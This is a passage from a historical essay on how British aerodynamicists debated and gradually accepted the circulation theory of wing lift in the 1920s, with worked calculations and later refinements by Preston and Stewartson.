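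The most persistent critic was Leonard Bairstow, who had run the aerodynamics department of the National Physical Laboratory and sat on the Advisory Committee. Sayers, who supported the German theory, called him a leader of the "anti-vorticist" movement. In his 1923 articles, Sayers reported that the critics admitted the theory gave results of "surprising accuracy for which they cannot account". Bairstow considered the theory unsound but could not explain why it worked so well. By then the two sides disagreed much less about the theory's numerical results than about whether its reasoning justified them.

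### The equations the critics trusted

The critics judged the circulation theory against the viscous equations. In his *Hydrodynamics*, Horace Lamb saw little reason to hesitate before accepting these as "a complete statement of the laws of viscosity". He cited Jean Poiseuille's experiments on narrow tubes, a case in which one can solve the equations exactly. Bairstow (1920), in *Applied Aerodynamics*, gives the result:

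volume per second = πd⁴(p₁ − p₂) / 128μl

Here d is the diameter of the tube, l its length, μ the viscosity, and p₁ and p₂ the pressures at the two ends. Doubling the diameter should multiply the flow by 16, and Poiseuille's measurements agreed.

Poiseuille's experiments were excellent evidence for the friction term and for the assumption that fluid sticks to a wall. But in a straight tube each particle keeps the same velocity all the way along, so the inertia term is zero. They therefore could not test how friction and inertia act together, which is the difficult part of the problem for a wing. Bairstow also described Osborne Reynolds's experiments with a streak of dye in a glass tube. At low speeds the streak stayed sharp, but at a certain speed it broke up into eddies and the formula failed. Bairstow believed that the viscous equations also covered eddying flow, though nobody could yet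 calculate it.

Bairstow objected that the ideal fluid slips freely along solid walls, exerts no force on a body unless one adds a special assumption, and tends to produce impossible negative pressures. He thought it "fundamentally impossible" for any such theory to represent a real fluid accurately. Taha's slides end the quotation there, which makes Bairstow sound more dogmatic than he was. In the next sentence, he admitted that these theories might still be a good approximation and that one had to study each before forming an opinion.

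He criticized the discontinuity theory just as harshly. He compared its pressures with measurements from the National Physical Laboratory on a flat plate at 10°. More than two-thirds of the measured force came from suction on the upper surface, where the theory predicted none. He also compared the measurements with an ideal flow without circulation, which gave no net force. But he did not compare them with the flow with circulation, the only one of the three ideal flows he discussed that gives both suction above the plate and a net lift. He then concluded that ideal-fluid theories were not satisfactory substitutes for experiment in most aeronautical problems.

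A few pages earlier, he had described Kutta's and Joukowski's work and mistakenly written that a wing-shaped body with circulation would experience some resistance. Their theorem gives no drag for any shape. So in 1920 one of the leading British specialists had not fully understood the theory he was judging.

Bairstow and Prandtl drew opposite conclusions from Fuhrmann's airship models. Prandtl saw a brilliant confirmation of theory, while Bairstow pointed out that anyone who relied on the ideal pressures would get the resistance wrong by 50 or 60 per cent. Both were right, because a small error in pressure can cause a large error in drag. In an ideal fluid the pressures on the front and back of the body cancel exactly, so even the small error at the tail changes the drag considerably. Lift does not depend on such a close cancellation, which is one reason the same approximation works better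 for a wing's lift than for its drag.

### How a circulation could start

The critics' best physical argument was that, by Kelvin's theorem, circulation can't start in an ideal fluid. It seemed inconsistent to neglect friction because it is small and then assume a motion that only friction could have produced. Sayers openly acknowledged that the theory uses viscosity to account for the circulation and then assumes that viscosity vanishes "for all other purposes".

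The German answer was the starting vortex. When a wing first moves, the flow has almost no circulation. Air from underneath turns sharply round the trailing edge and runs forward a little way along the upper surface before coming to rest. It moves extremely fast at the edge and slows just beyond it, so the pressure rises steeply there. The air closest to the surface has lost energy to friction in the boundary layer and cannot flow against this rise. It separates from the surface at the edge and rolls up into a vortex, which the wing leaves behind.

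If the stream runs from left to right, this vortex turns anticlockwise. Kelvin's theorem applies to a large loop that surrounds both the wing and the vortex and passes only through air that friction has not affected, so the circulation round that loop is still zero. A smaller loop round the vortex alone has an anticlockwise circulation, so a loop round the wing alone must have an equal clockwise one. The loop round the wing has to cut through the trail of air from the boundary layer. Friction has acted on that air, so the theorem does not require the circulation round the wing to be zero.

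As long as air turns round the trailing edge, the wing keeps shedding anticlockwise rotation, and the clockwise circulation round it keeps growing. This moves the point on the upper surface where the air comes to rest back towards the edge. Once that point reaches the edge, the air from above and below leaves smoothly, the wing sheds no more net rotation, and the circulation stops growing at the value that Kutta chose.

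For a long plate with a chord of 2 metres, at 5° and 30 metres per second, that value is about 16 square metres per second. The starting vortex has the same strength. When the plate has moved 20 metres away, the vortex pushes the air at the plate downwards at only 0.13 metres per second. This tilts the oncoming air by a quarter of a degree, a twentieth of the incidence, and the effect shrinks further with distance. A theory of steady flight can therefore leave out the starting vortex.

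In 1927 Prandtl lectured to the Royal Aeronautical Society in London on "The Generation of Vortices in Fluids of Small Viscosity". He showed photographs of the flow past a wing as the wing starts to move. At first the fluid curls round the trailing edge. Then a vortex grows there and falls behind, and the fluid leaves the edge smoothly. The photographs were strong evidence that a real fluid develops circulation in the way he had described, but they could not show that the equations of a viscous fluid lead to it.

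Prandtl also told his audience that one could neglect viscosity entirely behind sharp edges with "no serious error". This was consistent with his own explanation, though it can sound like a retraction. A smaller viscosity makes the boundary layer thinner but does not prevent it from coming away at the edge, and the total rotation in the layer depends mainly on the difference in speed across it. The vortex therefore has nearly the same strength whether the viscosity is small or very small. With no viscosity at all, there is no boundary layer and the argument no longer applies. The British were right that circulation cannot start in an ideal fluid, but this did not show that it could not start in air, which has a very small viscosity.

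### How much circulation

Kutta chose the amount of circulation that avoids an infinite speed at the trailing edge. Even someone who accepted that a wing has circulation could ask why it should have that amount. Friction prevents infinite speeds in real air whatever the circulation is, so avoiding one in the mathematics would be no reason to expect that amount around a real wing.

Bairstow's own book contained some evidence in Kutta's favour. It reproduced the engineer Henry Hele-Shaw's photographs of coloured streams of liquid flowing slowly between two glass plates set very close together. Friction against the glass is so strong that the speed at each point is proportional to the pressure gradient. Pressure returns to its starting value after one circuit of any loop, so the circulation must be zero. George Stokes had shown mathematically that this very viscous flow has the same streamlines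 as an ideal fluid, so Hele-Shaw's method produces a picture of ideal flow past a wing without circulation.

Bairstow noted that at a large enough incidence such a flow has a point on the back of the wing where the liquid comes to rest. He compared Hele-Shaw's picture with one that used oil drops to show the flow around a wing in open fluid, and remarked that nobody can ever recognise this rear point in freer flow. In an ideal flow, the point is absent from the upper surface only if the circulation is right for the flow to leave the trailing edge smoothly. Bairstow attributed the difference to the absence of the glass plates and didn't connect it with Kutta's rule.

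Sayers explained the rule through friction. In a real fluid, conditions that tend to produce very high speeds create vortices instead, so the flow can become steady only when the air leaves the edge smoothly. He conceded that the way a vortex at the edge sets up circulation round the whole wing "cannot be simply explained". The Cambridge mathematician George Batchelor, whom Taha quotes in his 2026 paper, later called it a "fortunate circumstance" that friction establishes exactly the circulation that lets one ignore friction afterwards.

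For practical work, Sayers suggested a simpler approach, taking the circulation from the measured lift instead of from Kutta's rule. He thought this gave the theory its real value. It suited a designer with a wind tunnel, but it left the critics' question open because the circulation, the most important number, now came from experiment.

### Loops through the wake

Another objection was that the circulation round a real wing might not have a definite value. Different loops round the wing are sure to give the same circulation only if the air between them contains no rotation. A real wing trails a wake of slower air from its boundary layers, and this air contains rotation. Every loop round the wing crosses the wake, and two loops that cross it differently can give different values. The formula L = ρUΓ then needs a rule for choosing the loop.

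Suppose the wake of the 2-metre plate is 10 centimetres thick and moves on average 6 metres per second slower than the air around it. One loop crosses the wake at right angles and another at 45°. The slanting loop follows the slow air for 10 centimetres in the direction of the stream, so the two results differ by 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 square metres per second. That is about 4 per cent of the circulation of 16, which a designer could tolerate. Behind a stalled wing, the wake might be a metre thick and 20 metres per second slower. The difference would then be 20 square metres per second, which is more than the whole circulation in the example.

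At small incidence this was more a problem of definition than a serious numerical error. Taylor dealt with it himself in a note showing that the formula holds closely for loops that cross the wake at right angles. Sydney Chapman approved the note for the Royal Society in *Referee's report by Sydney Chapman* (1925).

### Stall and drag

The critics also complained that the circulation theory did not predict the stall. In Betz's test of a Joukowski wing, the measured lift stopped rising at an incidence of about 10°, while the calculated lift kept increasing. Even Sayers called this the one "really disconcerting feature" of the comparison. Stalling was dangerous for pilots, and according to *Flying*, the British wanted a theory that would explain how a wing behaves at any angle. Prandtl concentrated on the small range of angles at which aeroplanes normally fly.

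Sayers thought it unfair to blame a theory that expressly neglects viscosity for failing to predict an effect of viscosity. He also hoped that the theory might lead to an explanation, and proposed his own rule for when a wing stalls. A wing has its best ratio of lift to drag when its total drag is twice its induced drag. Sayers noticed that as the incidence increases further, many wings stall close to the point where the total drag is again twice the induced drag, and he suspected a physical connection.

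The evidence for this rule was weak. Drag rises so steeply near the stall that its curve would cross almost any reference curve nearby, and Sayers noted the steep rise. Some thin strut sections did not follow the rule. The rule also required the whole drag curve from a wind tunnel, which would already show the designer where the wing stalled. The critics were therefore right that the theory could not explain stalling in 1923.

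They were also right about profile drag, which had to be measured because Prandtl's theory did not predict it. How much this matters depends on the speed. For a wing with an aspect ratio of 7 and a profile drag coefficient of 0.016, the induced drag coefficient in slow flight, at a lift coefficient of 1, is 0.045, and the theory accounts for nearly three-quarters of the drag. In fast flight, at a lift coefficient of 0.2, the induced drag coefficient falls to 0.0018. If the profile drag coefficient stays the same, the theory accounts for only about a tenth of the drag. A designer trying to raise an aeroplane's top speed would therefore learn little about its drag from Prandtl's formulas.

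Some British specialists also objected to Prandtl's simplification that the trailing vortices run straight back from the wing. In a small, very fast American wind tunnel, water vapour had condensed in the vortex from a wing tip, so people could see and photograph it. The critics held that the real arrangement invalidated the mathematics. Sayers replied that any arrangement of vortices causes a definite induced drag, and that one can always find a straight arrangement with the same effect. That alone does not show that Prandtl had chosen the right one. The better evidence was that his formulas had successfully converted experimental measurements between wings of different aspect ratios.

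### True results from false premises

These complaints reflected a more general one, that the accuracy of the German results did not prove that the theory explained lift, since a true conclusion can follow from a false premise. At a meeting of the Royal Aeronautical Society in 1923, Bairstow objected to an account of lift that did not mention viscosity, "a fundamental property of air on which its motion depends". He said that Stokes's equations were enough to explain both steady and eddying flow, and that they did not appear in Prandtl's theory.

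Archibald Low, who supported the circulation theory, had no objection to paying scientists for strictly abstract studies. But he said nobody knew when these would produce anything useful, and added, "As an engineer, I do not intend to wait for them on this occasion." Sayers thought a theory was valid if it brought order to a set of facts accurately enough for practical purposes, and that it remained valid until someone produced a more accurate or more complete one.

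Low's answer justifies using the theory, but not believing that it explains anything. Sayers avoided the problem by expecting less of a theory than Bairstow did. Prandtl's boundary-layer theory offers a better reply. It explains why neglecting viscosity does little harm over most of the flow, and gives some indication of where the circulation theory should fail. This distinguishes the circulation theory from a formula that works by luck, which would come with no explanation of its successes or failures.

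The objection also applied to any calculation Bairstow could make himself. Bloor, in a passage quoted by Johnson (2012), writes that the supporters of circulation showed how "simple falsehoods could yield dependable conclusions". Bairstow wanted to avoid falsehoods altogether, but he could not solve the full equations either, so he too had to use equations he knew to be inexact.

### Bairstow, Cave and Lang

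On 27 June 1923, Bairstow presented his alternative at the International Air Congress in London. According to Bloor's account, quoted at length in Johnson's *The Enigma of Aerofoil 3* (2012), Bairstow wanted to derive all the main facts about a wing, including lift, drag and stalling, from Stokes's equations "by mathematical argument and without recourse to experiment". Experiment would supply only the boundary conditions, above all that air sticks to the surface. Bairstow relied on measurements by Thomas Stanton and J. R. Pannell, who had found that fluid still sticks to the wall when the flow is full of eddies, and that the only property of the fluid that matters is its viscosity divided by its density.

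Bairstow had already begun this work with two collaborators, B. M. Cave and E. D. Lang. Their first paper, *The two-dimensional slow motion of viscous fluids* (Lang, Bairstow and Cave, 1922), dealt with very slow flow, in which one can neglect inertia altogether. In two dimensions the viscous equations then reduce to

∇⁴ψ = 0

where ψ is the stream function, which is constant along each streamline. This equation is linear, and engineers also use it for the bending of thin plates. Government research money allowed two of the three to work on the problem full time, and Imperial College in London gave them a room.

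The equation has a serious defect when a cylinder moves through fluid without limits. Stokes had used the same approximation to find the resistance of a slowly moving sphere, but no such solution exists for a cylinder. However slow the motion, inertia becomes as important as friction far enough from the body, and in two dimensions one cannot neglect it there. The Swedish mathematician Carl Wilhelm Oseen had found a way round this, which MacTutor's *Wilhelm Oseen and Stokes' paradox* describes. He kept the inertia term but simplified it so that the equation stayed linear:

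ρU ∂**v**/∂x = −∇p + μ∇²**v**

Oseen replaced the first **v** in the term **v**·∇**v** with the constant velocity U of the undisturbed stream. This is accurate far from the body, where the fluid moves at nearly that velocity, but wrong at the surface, where the fluid is at rest.

Taylor refereed the first paper for the Royal Society. He recommended it and pointed to Oseen's work, according to the archive's entry for *Referee's report by Geoffrey Ingram Taylor* (1921). Bairstow, Cave and Lang then wrote "The Resistance of a Cylinder Moving in a Viscous Fluid", published in 1923. Taylor (1922) recommended printing it in full, and Havelock, the other referee, called it "interesting and a substantial contribution" (*Referee's report by Thomas Henry Havelock*, 1922). When the three submitted a supplement in May 1923, Havelock (1923) also referred to work by Arthur Berry and Lorna Swain. British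 mathematicians clearly considered this a respectable line of research.

Bairstow, Cave and Lang also applied Oseen's equation to a flat plate lying edgeways in the stream. They imagined elementary disturbances called doublets spread along the plate, and looked for the strengths that would bring the fluid to rest everywhere on its surface. This gave an integral equation, in which the unknown strength at each point depends on the strengths at all the others. They replaced it with a set of simultaneous equations, found the coefficients from graphs, and carried out the process for only two cases. Ten years later, N. A. V. Piercy and H. F. Winny called this process "cumbersome" and improved on it in *The skin friction of flat plates to Oseen's approximation*.

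The cases differed in their Reynolds number, which is speed times length times density, divided by viscosity. It measures how important inertia is compared with friction. The table shows the length of plate, or wing chord, needed to reach each value in air moving at 30 metres per second.

| Case | Reynolds number | Length at 30 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First plate | 4 | 0.002 mm |
| Second plate | 40,000 | 2 cm |
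| Wing of a small aeroplane | 4,000,000 | 2 m |

The second plate was at least comparable in size with a small wind tunnel model. But at such high Reynolds numbers most of the friction arises in a thin layer next to the plate, where Oseen's approximation is wrong. For a long plate in this range, his equation gives a coefficient of skin friction of 2.26 divided by the square root of the Reynolds number. In 1908 Heinrich Blasius, a student of Prandtl's, had used boundary-layer theory to obtain 1.33 instead of 2.26, and later experiments tended to confirm his result. Oseen's equation therefore overestimates the friction by about 70 per cent. Bairstow considered Prandtl's method less fundamental, but it predicted this viscous friction more accurately.

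None of this could help a wing designer. A plate parallel to the flow has no lift, and neither does a cylinder in a symmetrical flow. A wing would have needed a new calculation for every section and angle, and the approximation was unsuitable at the Reynolds numbers involved. Testing a model in a wind tunnel would have been far quicker.

In 1925 Richard Southwell told the Royal Aeronautical Society that no problem was as fundamental as why an aerofoil lifts, and that "we have next to no idea". He called the viscous equations about the most intractable in mathematical physics. *Flying* points out that by then the Germans had solved the problem for all practical purposes. But Southwell was asking for a derivation of lift from the viscous equations, which nobody had produced.

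## Tests and calculations that won British acceptance, 1921 to 1930

While Bairstow was still trying to solve the viscous equations, other British specialists started to calculate with the German theory. This work began at the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, whose staff made contact with Prandtl's laboratory at Göttingen in 1921. Hermann Glauert, a mathematician at Farnborough, spent much of the next five years turning the German work into reports and then a textbook that British engineers could use.

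Glauert had the same Cambridge training as Taylor and Lamb. According to a 1934 obituary, *Hermann Glauert*, he took a first in the Tripos, Cambridge's mathematics degree examination, and won prizes in astronomy and mathematics before he joined Farnborough in 1916. *Hermann Glauert FRS, FRAeS (1892-1934)* (Ackroyd and Riley, 2011) describes him as well placed to appreciate Prandtl's theory. He kept up with later German research, which sometimes gave him the starting point for his own. A colleague who lodged in the same house remembered that he could explain difficult things simply.

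One task was to put the formulas into British notation. The British coefficients K_L and K_D are half the German C_L and C_D, so Prandtl's induced drag coefficient, C_L²/πA, becomes

K_D = 2K_L²/πA

and the induced angle becomes 2K_L/πA. An engineer who put British coefficients into the German formula would find only half the induced drag. Sayers printed the British versions in his articles of 1923, because British laboratories usually tested wings at an aspect ratio of 6 and designers often wanted another. To convert such a test to an aspect ratio of 8 at K_L = 0.5, a designer subtracts 0.0066 from the measured K_D and 0.76° from the incidence. Sayers thought the formulas accurate enough for wings with rounded or moderately tapered ends. For a wing that tapers to a point at each tip, they give about 12 per cent too little induced drag.

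### Correcting the wind tunnel

British specialists who doubted the theory usually trusted wind tunnels. But a tunnel's walls change the flow round a model, and calculating the size of that change requires the theory. Glauert's 1923 report, *The interference of wind channel walls on the aerodynamic characteristics of wings*, deals with this subject. Ackroyd lists it among Glauert's early papers for the Aeronautical Research Committee, formerly the Advisory Committee.

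Air cannot flow through a wall. To calculate the flow around a vortex near a wall, a mathematician replaces the wall with an imaginary vortex, called an image, positioned on the far side so that the two vortices together produce no flow across the line where the wall stood. In a round tunnel of radius R, a trailing vortex at a distance s from the axis needs an image outside the tunnel, R²/s from the axis. The image turns the opposite way, so it pushes the air at the model upwards.

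Each image produces a speed of Γ/4πr at the wing, as a real trailing vortex does. On the axis, the two images together therefore produce an upward speed of

2 × Γ/(4πR²/s) = Γs/2πR²

The lift is ρUΓ × 2s, because the two vortices are 2s apart. It is also ½ρU²S C_L, so Γs equals ¼US C_L. Substituting this and dividing by U gives the angle by which the walls tilt the air upwards:

upward angle (in radians) = S C_L/8πR²

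The tilt reduces the drag coefficient by the same angle multiplied by C_L.

A model with a span of 1 metre and an aspect ratio of 6 has an area of a sixth of a square metre. At a lift coefficient of 1, the walls of a tunnel 2 metres across change the airflow's direction by 0.38° and reduce the model's drag coefficient by 0.0066. Its induced drag coefficient in free air would be 0.053, so the walls reduce it by an eighth, the proportion Prandtl had given for a model half as wide as its tunnel.

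The correction matters most when an experimenter compares several wings. Experimenters usually measured the effect of aspect ratio by testing models with the same chord and increasing spans in the same tunnel. The influence of the walls grew with the span, so these tests measured the effects of aspect ratio and the walls together. The table shows the induced drag coefficients that the formula gives for three such models in the 2-metre tunnel at a lift coefficient of 1.

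| Span | Aspect ratio | In free air | In the tunnel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 m | 3 | 0.106 | 0.103 |
| 1.0 m | 6 | 0.053 | 0.046 |
| 1.5 m | 9 | 0.035 | 0.025 |

The last row is only approximate, since the formula assumes a model that is small compared with the tunnel. Even so, the raw measurements overstate the benefit of raising the aspect ratio from 6 to 9 by nearly a fifth. Sayers wrote that earlier tests of this kind had been of very limited value and sometimes "distinctly misleading".

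Experimenters later checked the corrections with cylinders and wings in about ten sizes of channel. In *Research on Channel Wall Interference*, they reported agreement with the theory for channels of reasonable size. They also took measurements in much narrower channels, where the theory no longer applied. Glauert wrote in *The interference on the characteristics of an aerofoil in a wind tunnel* (1932) that the approximate formulas for rectangular tunnels had been in use for several years. The mathematicians Terazawa and Rosenhead had found more accurate formulas, but in a form too complicated for numerical work, so Glauert simplified Rosenhead's. Such corrections made it hard to use experiments as evidence against the circulation theory, because accurate measurements now depended partly on that theory.

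### Biplanes, flaps and propellers

Biplanes were a practical reason to learn the theory. A designer can change the gap between the wings, move one wing forward or set them at different angles, and each arrangement used to need its own model.

Sayers explained the interference between the two wings to British readers as three effects. The vortices behind each wing push air down onto the other, so both need a larger incidence for the same lift. The circulation round the lower wing speeds up the air at the upper wing, while the upper wing's circulation slows the air at the lower one. If one wing is ahead of the other, the rear wing's circulation also pushes the air up at the front wing, and the front wing's circulation pushes it down at the rear one.

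Exact biplane calculations were too laborious for a design office. Munk's method of replacing the biplane with an equivalent monoplane gave the total drag and incidence quickly, though not how the two wings shared the lift. The method's factor differed from the measured one by only about 5 per cent in practical cases. Sayers admitted that experiments had not confirmed the biplane results as well as those for aspect ratio. He argued that designers could still use the biplane results, because their errors were probably smaller than those made in scaling any model up to a full-sized aeroplane.

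In 1924 Glauert published his own theory of thin aerofoils, which dealt with the shape of the wing section. British designers were producing new sections by taking a good symmetrical one and bending its centre line into an arc. Wind tunnel tests confirmed the theory behind this method, and the new sections compared well with older ones found by trial and error.

Glauert extended his theory to a wing with a hinged flap in a report of 1927. If the flap takes up a fraction E of the chord, turning it by a small angle has the same effect on lift as turning the whole wing by that angle multiplied by

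(2/π)[√(E(1 − E)) + arcsin √E]

For a flap that occupies the rear fifth of the chord, the formula gives 0.55. Lowering the flap by 10° therefore adds as much lift as raising the incidence of the whole wing by 5.5°, which increases C_L by about 0.6 (0.3 in British units). Such a small flap has this much effect because, by the Kutta condition, the direction of the trailing edge controls the circulation round the entire section. A real flap adds less lift because the boundary layer thickens near the hinge, but designers could use the formula to estimate how large a control surface to start with.

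A propeller blade is a wing that moves along a spiral, so it leaves spiral vortices behind it. Sayers compared the blade to a wing in a very tall stack of wings. The gap between neighbouring wings is the distance the aeroplane advances in one turn of the propeller, divided by the number of blades. At 40 metres per second, a two-bladed propeller that turns 20 times a second advances 2 metres per turn, so the gap is 1 metre. The vortices determine how fast the air flows into the propeller, which designers had argued about for years.

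The British mathematician Sydney Goldstein later solved the flow for an ideal propeller with a finite number of blades. Lock (1930) adapted the solution for designers in *The application of Goldstein's theory to the practical design of airscrews*. By then British mathematicians were extending the vortex theory themselves.

### The argument over evidence

Glauert, Bairstow and Archibald Low spoke in the same morning session of the International Air Congress in June 1923, according to Johnson's extracts from Bloor. The audience could therefore compare Bairstow's programme for deriving lift from Stokes's equations with Glauert's circulation theory, which already gave numerical results.

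That year Glauert also invited readers of the Royal Aeronautical Society's journal to discuss the principles of Prandtl's theory rather than its detailed applications. He wanted a theory that would explain where the forces on a wing come from as well as provide a way to calculate them, whereas Sayers and Low were content with a theory that worked.

A reply in the journal, *Note on the Experimental Aspect of one of the Assumptions*, welcomed the invitation but warned that rough agreement over a limited range does not justify extrapolating beyond it. This was a better objection than the general complaint about friction, because an experimenter could address it. It had limited force for everyday design, because the Göttingen tests had covered aspect ratios from 1 to 7, and most conversions a designer needed fell within or close to that range.

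At the National Physical Laboratory, Arthur Fage and H. L. Nixon tested the conversion by using measurements on finite wings to predict the lift and drag of an infinite one. This is the largest step the formula allows, because setting 1/A to zero removes all the induced drag and the whole induced angle. For a wing with an aspect ratio of 6 at a lift coefficient of 1, the calculation subtracts 0.053 from the drag coefficient and 3.0° from the incidence. In 1924 the Committee also published a report on the evidence, *Experimental tests of the vortex theory of aerofoils*.

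These comparisons tested formulas for lift and drag but did not measure circulation directly, so a critic could still regard the circulation as a mathematical device that happened to give the right forces.

### Measuring the circulation

L. W. Bryant and D. H. Williams, also at the National Physical Laboratory, answered this point by measuring the speed and direction of the air at many points round a wing. Their model stretched across the tunnel from wall to wall because they wanted the flow round a wing of infinite span. From these measurements they could calculate the circulation around loops of different shapes and sizes, then compare ρUΓ with the lift.

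This is difficult because the circulation is a small difference between large quantities. For example, a model with a chord of 20 centimetres and a lift coefficient of 0.8 in a wind of 20 metres per second should have a circulation of 1.6 square metres per second. Around a square loop with sides of 60 centimetres, this corresponds to an average speed along the loop of only 0.67 metres per second, or about 3 per cent of the wind speed.

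If an instrument reads every speed 1 per cent too high, the measured circulation is only 1 per cent too high, because the loop runs with the wind along the top and against it along the bottom, and the errors mostly cancel. A constant error in direction cancels between the front and the back. Unevenness in the tunnel's own wind is more serious. If the wind without the wing is 1 per cent faster along the top of this loop than along the bottom, the measured circulation is wrong by 7.5 per cent.

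Bryant and Williams found nearly the same circulation around different loops, and it agreed closely with the lift. This showed that the circulation existed in real air. The experiment did not depend on the Kutta condition, because they measured the circulation instead of predicting it. For the same reason, it could not show why a wing has that much circulation or how the circulation begins. Explaining this still required Prandtl's account of the starting vortex.

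### Taylor's appendix

The measured circulation could still depend on how a loop crossed the wake, as the critics had objected. In an appendix to the 1924 version of the report, Taylor argued that the circulation is very nearly the same on all loops that cut the wake at right angles.

The momentum of the air shows why these loops are also the right ones for calculating lift. Let H be the total pressure, p + ½ρV². Outside the wake H is the same everywhere, by Bernoulli's relation. Inside the wake it is lower by some amount ΔH, because friction has taken energy from the air. If one repeats Prandtl's proof of the lift theorem for a large loop but allows for this loss, the result is

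L = ρUΓ ± ΔH × d

where d is the distance that the loop runs along the stream while it crosses the wake. The sign depends on which way the loop slants. A loop that crosses at right angles has d = 0, so the extra term disappears and L = ρUΓ remains.

In the earlier example of a 2-metre plate, the wake was 10 centimetres thick and 6 metres per second slower than the surrounding air, which moved at 30. A loop crossing the wake at 45° gave a circulation that differed by 0.6 square metres per second, which would change the calculated lift by about 22 newtons per metre of span. The loss of total pressure in this wake is 194 newtons per square metre and d is 10 centimetres, so the extra term is about 19 newtons per metre in the opposite direction, which cancels nearly all of the difference. The small remainder comes from squares of the velocity changes, which the formula neglects.

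This argument weakened the objection that circulation applies only to an ideal fluid. It holds whatever the effects of friction close to the wing, provided that the air outside the wake is free of rotation and the loop is large. Under those conditions, a wing that produces lift must have a circulation of about L/ρU round it. Bairstow could still ask for a derivation of the lift from Stokes's equations, but any successful derivation would have to include this circulation.

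Other measurements supported Taylor's account. In 1925 a British experimenter mapped the airflow round a rotating cylinder and found that the circulation changed little between loops enclosing more than about twice the cylinder's cross-sectional area. The wake as a whole had no circulation, because the rotation in its upper and lower halves was equal and opposite. The circulation was larger than the average lift implied, because the map covered only the middle of the cylinder, where the lift was 15 to 20 per cent above average. Later in the decade, *Summaries of Technical Papers Received*, a digest in the Royal Aeronautical Society's journal, included a finding that an asymmetric body sheds rotation from its two sides at the same rate. Otherwise the circulation round the body would keep changing and the flow could not become steady.

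Bryant and Williams also submitted their work to the Royal Society. Taylor refereed the main paper and recommended publishing it in full, in a report that reached the Society on 8 June 1925. He was hardly an independent judge, because he had written an appendix to the paper. A week later, in *Referee's report by Horace Lamb*, Lamb (1925) also recommended full publication. Lamb's support is stronger evidence of a change in British opinion, because British mathematicians had learned their hydrodynamics from his textbook. The Society sent the appendix to Chapman, who approved it the same month. The appendix appeared with the paper in the *Philosophical Transactions* in 1926, as a note on how a wing's lift is related to its circulation.

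### Glauert's textbook and the remaining doubts

Cambridge University Press published Glauert's textbook in 1926. Judging by the contents of a later edition, *The elements of aerofoil and airscrew theory* (Glauert, 1983), he began with Bernoulli's relation and circulation, whereas Bairstow wanted to start from the viscous equations. Glauert then used the conformal map to turn a circle into a wing. Viscosity comes only in the eighth chapter, after the wing of infinite span and just before a chapter on the basis of aerofoil theory. Later chapters cover finite wings, biplanes, wind tunnel interference on aerofoils and, finally, propellers. A student could therefore learn the German theory from a British book without first reading the scattered German papers.

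Practising designers were learning the theory at about the same time. Sayers lectured on it to the Institution of Aeronautical Engineers, using what he called the standard expressions in the units of the drawing office. One listener said he had tried to read Prandtl's book and now understood much more of it. Low thought the subject was already becoming "exhausted and familiar". The Institution gave Sayers a medal for the most valuable paper of its 1925–26 session.

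By then most British specialists accepted the theory as a method of calculation. Those at Farnborough had done so by 1923, when Glauert was already using it to correct wind tunnel measurements. Staff at the National Physical Laboratory took longer. In a review of Bloor's history, Fred Starr writes that they accepted the theory reluctantly, and largely because of Glauert. Even Bairstow had conceded by 1923 that its results were surprisingly accurate, though he still thought the theory unsound.

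The British accepted the theory as an explanation more slowly and less completely. Glauert had sought an explanation from the start. Taylor had called it useless in 1914 to study only irrotational motion, and in 1924 he showed how circulation and lift are connected in real air. Lamb approved the Bryant and Williams paper and also added circulation, in a report of April 1928, to a calculation of the flow of a compressible fluid past a cylinder.

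Southwell is the clearest example of someone who wanted a derivation as well as measurements. Bryant and Williams had already measured the circulation when he told the Royal Aeronautical Society in 1925 that nobody really knew why a wing lifts. *Flying* quotes him as adding that "we can hardly rest satisfied with the present position".

Five years later Southwell returned to the subject in his James Forrest Lecture to British engineers, published as Southwell (1930), *Aeronautical Progress, 1914 to 1930*. Lanchester had given the 1914 lecture, on flying machines, and Southwell's subtitle referred to the fundamentals of aerodynamic theory "as laid down in 1914". Lanchester, Kutta and Joukowski had all published their work on circulation by 1914, but most British specialists did not accept the theory for another decade.

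## What became of the objections after 1930

By 1930 most British specialists used the circulation theory in their calculations, but several of their objections still had no mathematical answer. Nobody had proved that the circulation round a real wing has one definite value, or derived Kutta's value from the viscous equations. Bairstow had hoped to compute lift, drag and stalling from those equations, but nobody could do this either.

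### Loops through the wake

Taylor argued in 1924 that the circulation is very nearly the same around all loops that enclose a wing and cut its wake at right angles. In 1943 the British aerodynamicist J. H. Preston published what he believed was a proof that these circulations are exactly equal, and the mathematician George Temple gave a more rigorous proof the same year. Engineers needed the theorem to calculate how much lift a wing loses because of its boundary layer.

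In the 1950s Preston went back to the theorem and concluded that it is not quite true. For simplicity, he worked with a wing that blows a jet of air from its trailing edge, then deduced the effect of an ordinary wake from that case.

The reason has to do with the bending of the wake. If two loops cut it at different places, their circulations differ by the circulation round the stretch of wake in between. Along a straight wake, the pressure is the same on both sides, so by Bernoulli's relation the air outside moves equally fast on both sides and the two contributions cancel. A curved wake needs a higher pressure on the outside of the bend to turn the air. But slow air takes less force to turn than fast air, so the pressure difference is slightly too small for the contributions to cancel. To a good approximation, the remainder is

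difference in circulation = U × ∫(1 − V²/U²) dn × angle of turn

where the integral runs across the wake and the angle is in radians. In the earlier example of a 2-metre plate, the wake was 10 centimetres thick and moved at 24 metres per second in a stream of 30, so the integral is 3.6 centimetres. If the wake leaves the plate at 5° and gradually straightens out, the difference is 0.09 square metres per second, about 0.6 per cent of the plate's circulation.

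Preston expected the effect on lift to be negligible below the stall. He thought it could be important with a strong jet, because the jet carries a lot of momentum and takes a large force to turn. The critics were therefore right that the circulation round a real wing has no perfectly definite value, but for an unstalled wing the uncertainty is much smaller than other errors in the theory.

### Friction at the trailing edge

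It took longer to show why friction gives a wing the circulation that Kutta chose. Prandtl's boundary-layer equations could not settle this because they assume that the flow changes gradually along the stream. At the trailing edge of a plate the flow changes abruptly, because the air next to the surface is at rest until the plate ends and then starts to move.

Keith Stewartson in Britain and Arthur Messiter in the United States independently worked out what happens at the trailing edge, in papers of 1969 and 1970. They started with a flat plate lying edgeways in the stream and divided the air near its trailing edge into three layers. In a very thin sublayer next to the plate, friction is as strong as inertia. The rest of the boundary layer simply shifts up or down as the sublayer changes thickness. Outside the boundary layer, the air behaves like an ideal fluid, and the shift changes its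 pressure. The new pressure affects the sublayer in turn, so one has to solve for all three layers together.

A rough calculation gives the size of the region. Let Re be the Reynolds number, and measure lengths in chords and speeds in units of U. The boundary layer is about 1/√Re thick, so at a small height y the air moves at about y√Re. If the region has length x, friction and inertia balance in the sublayer when

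y³ ≈ x/Re^(3/2)

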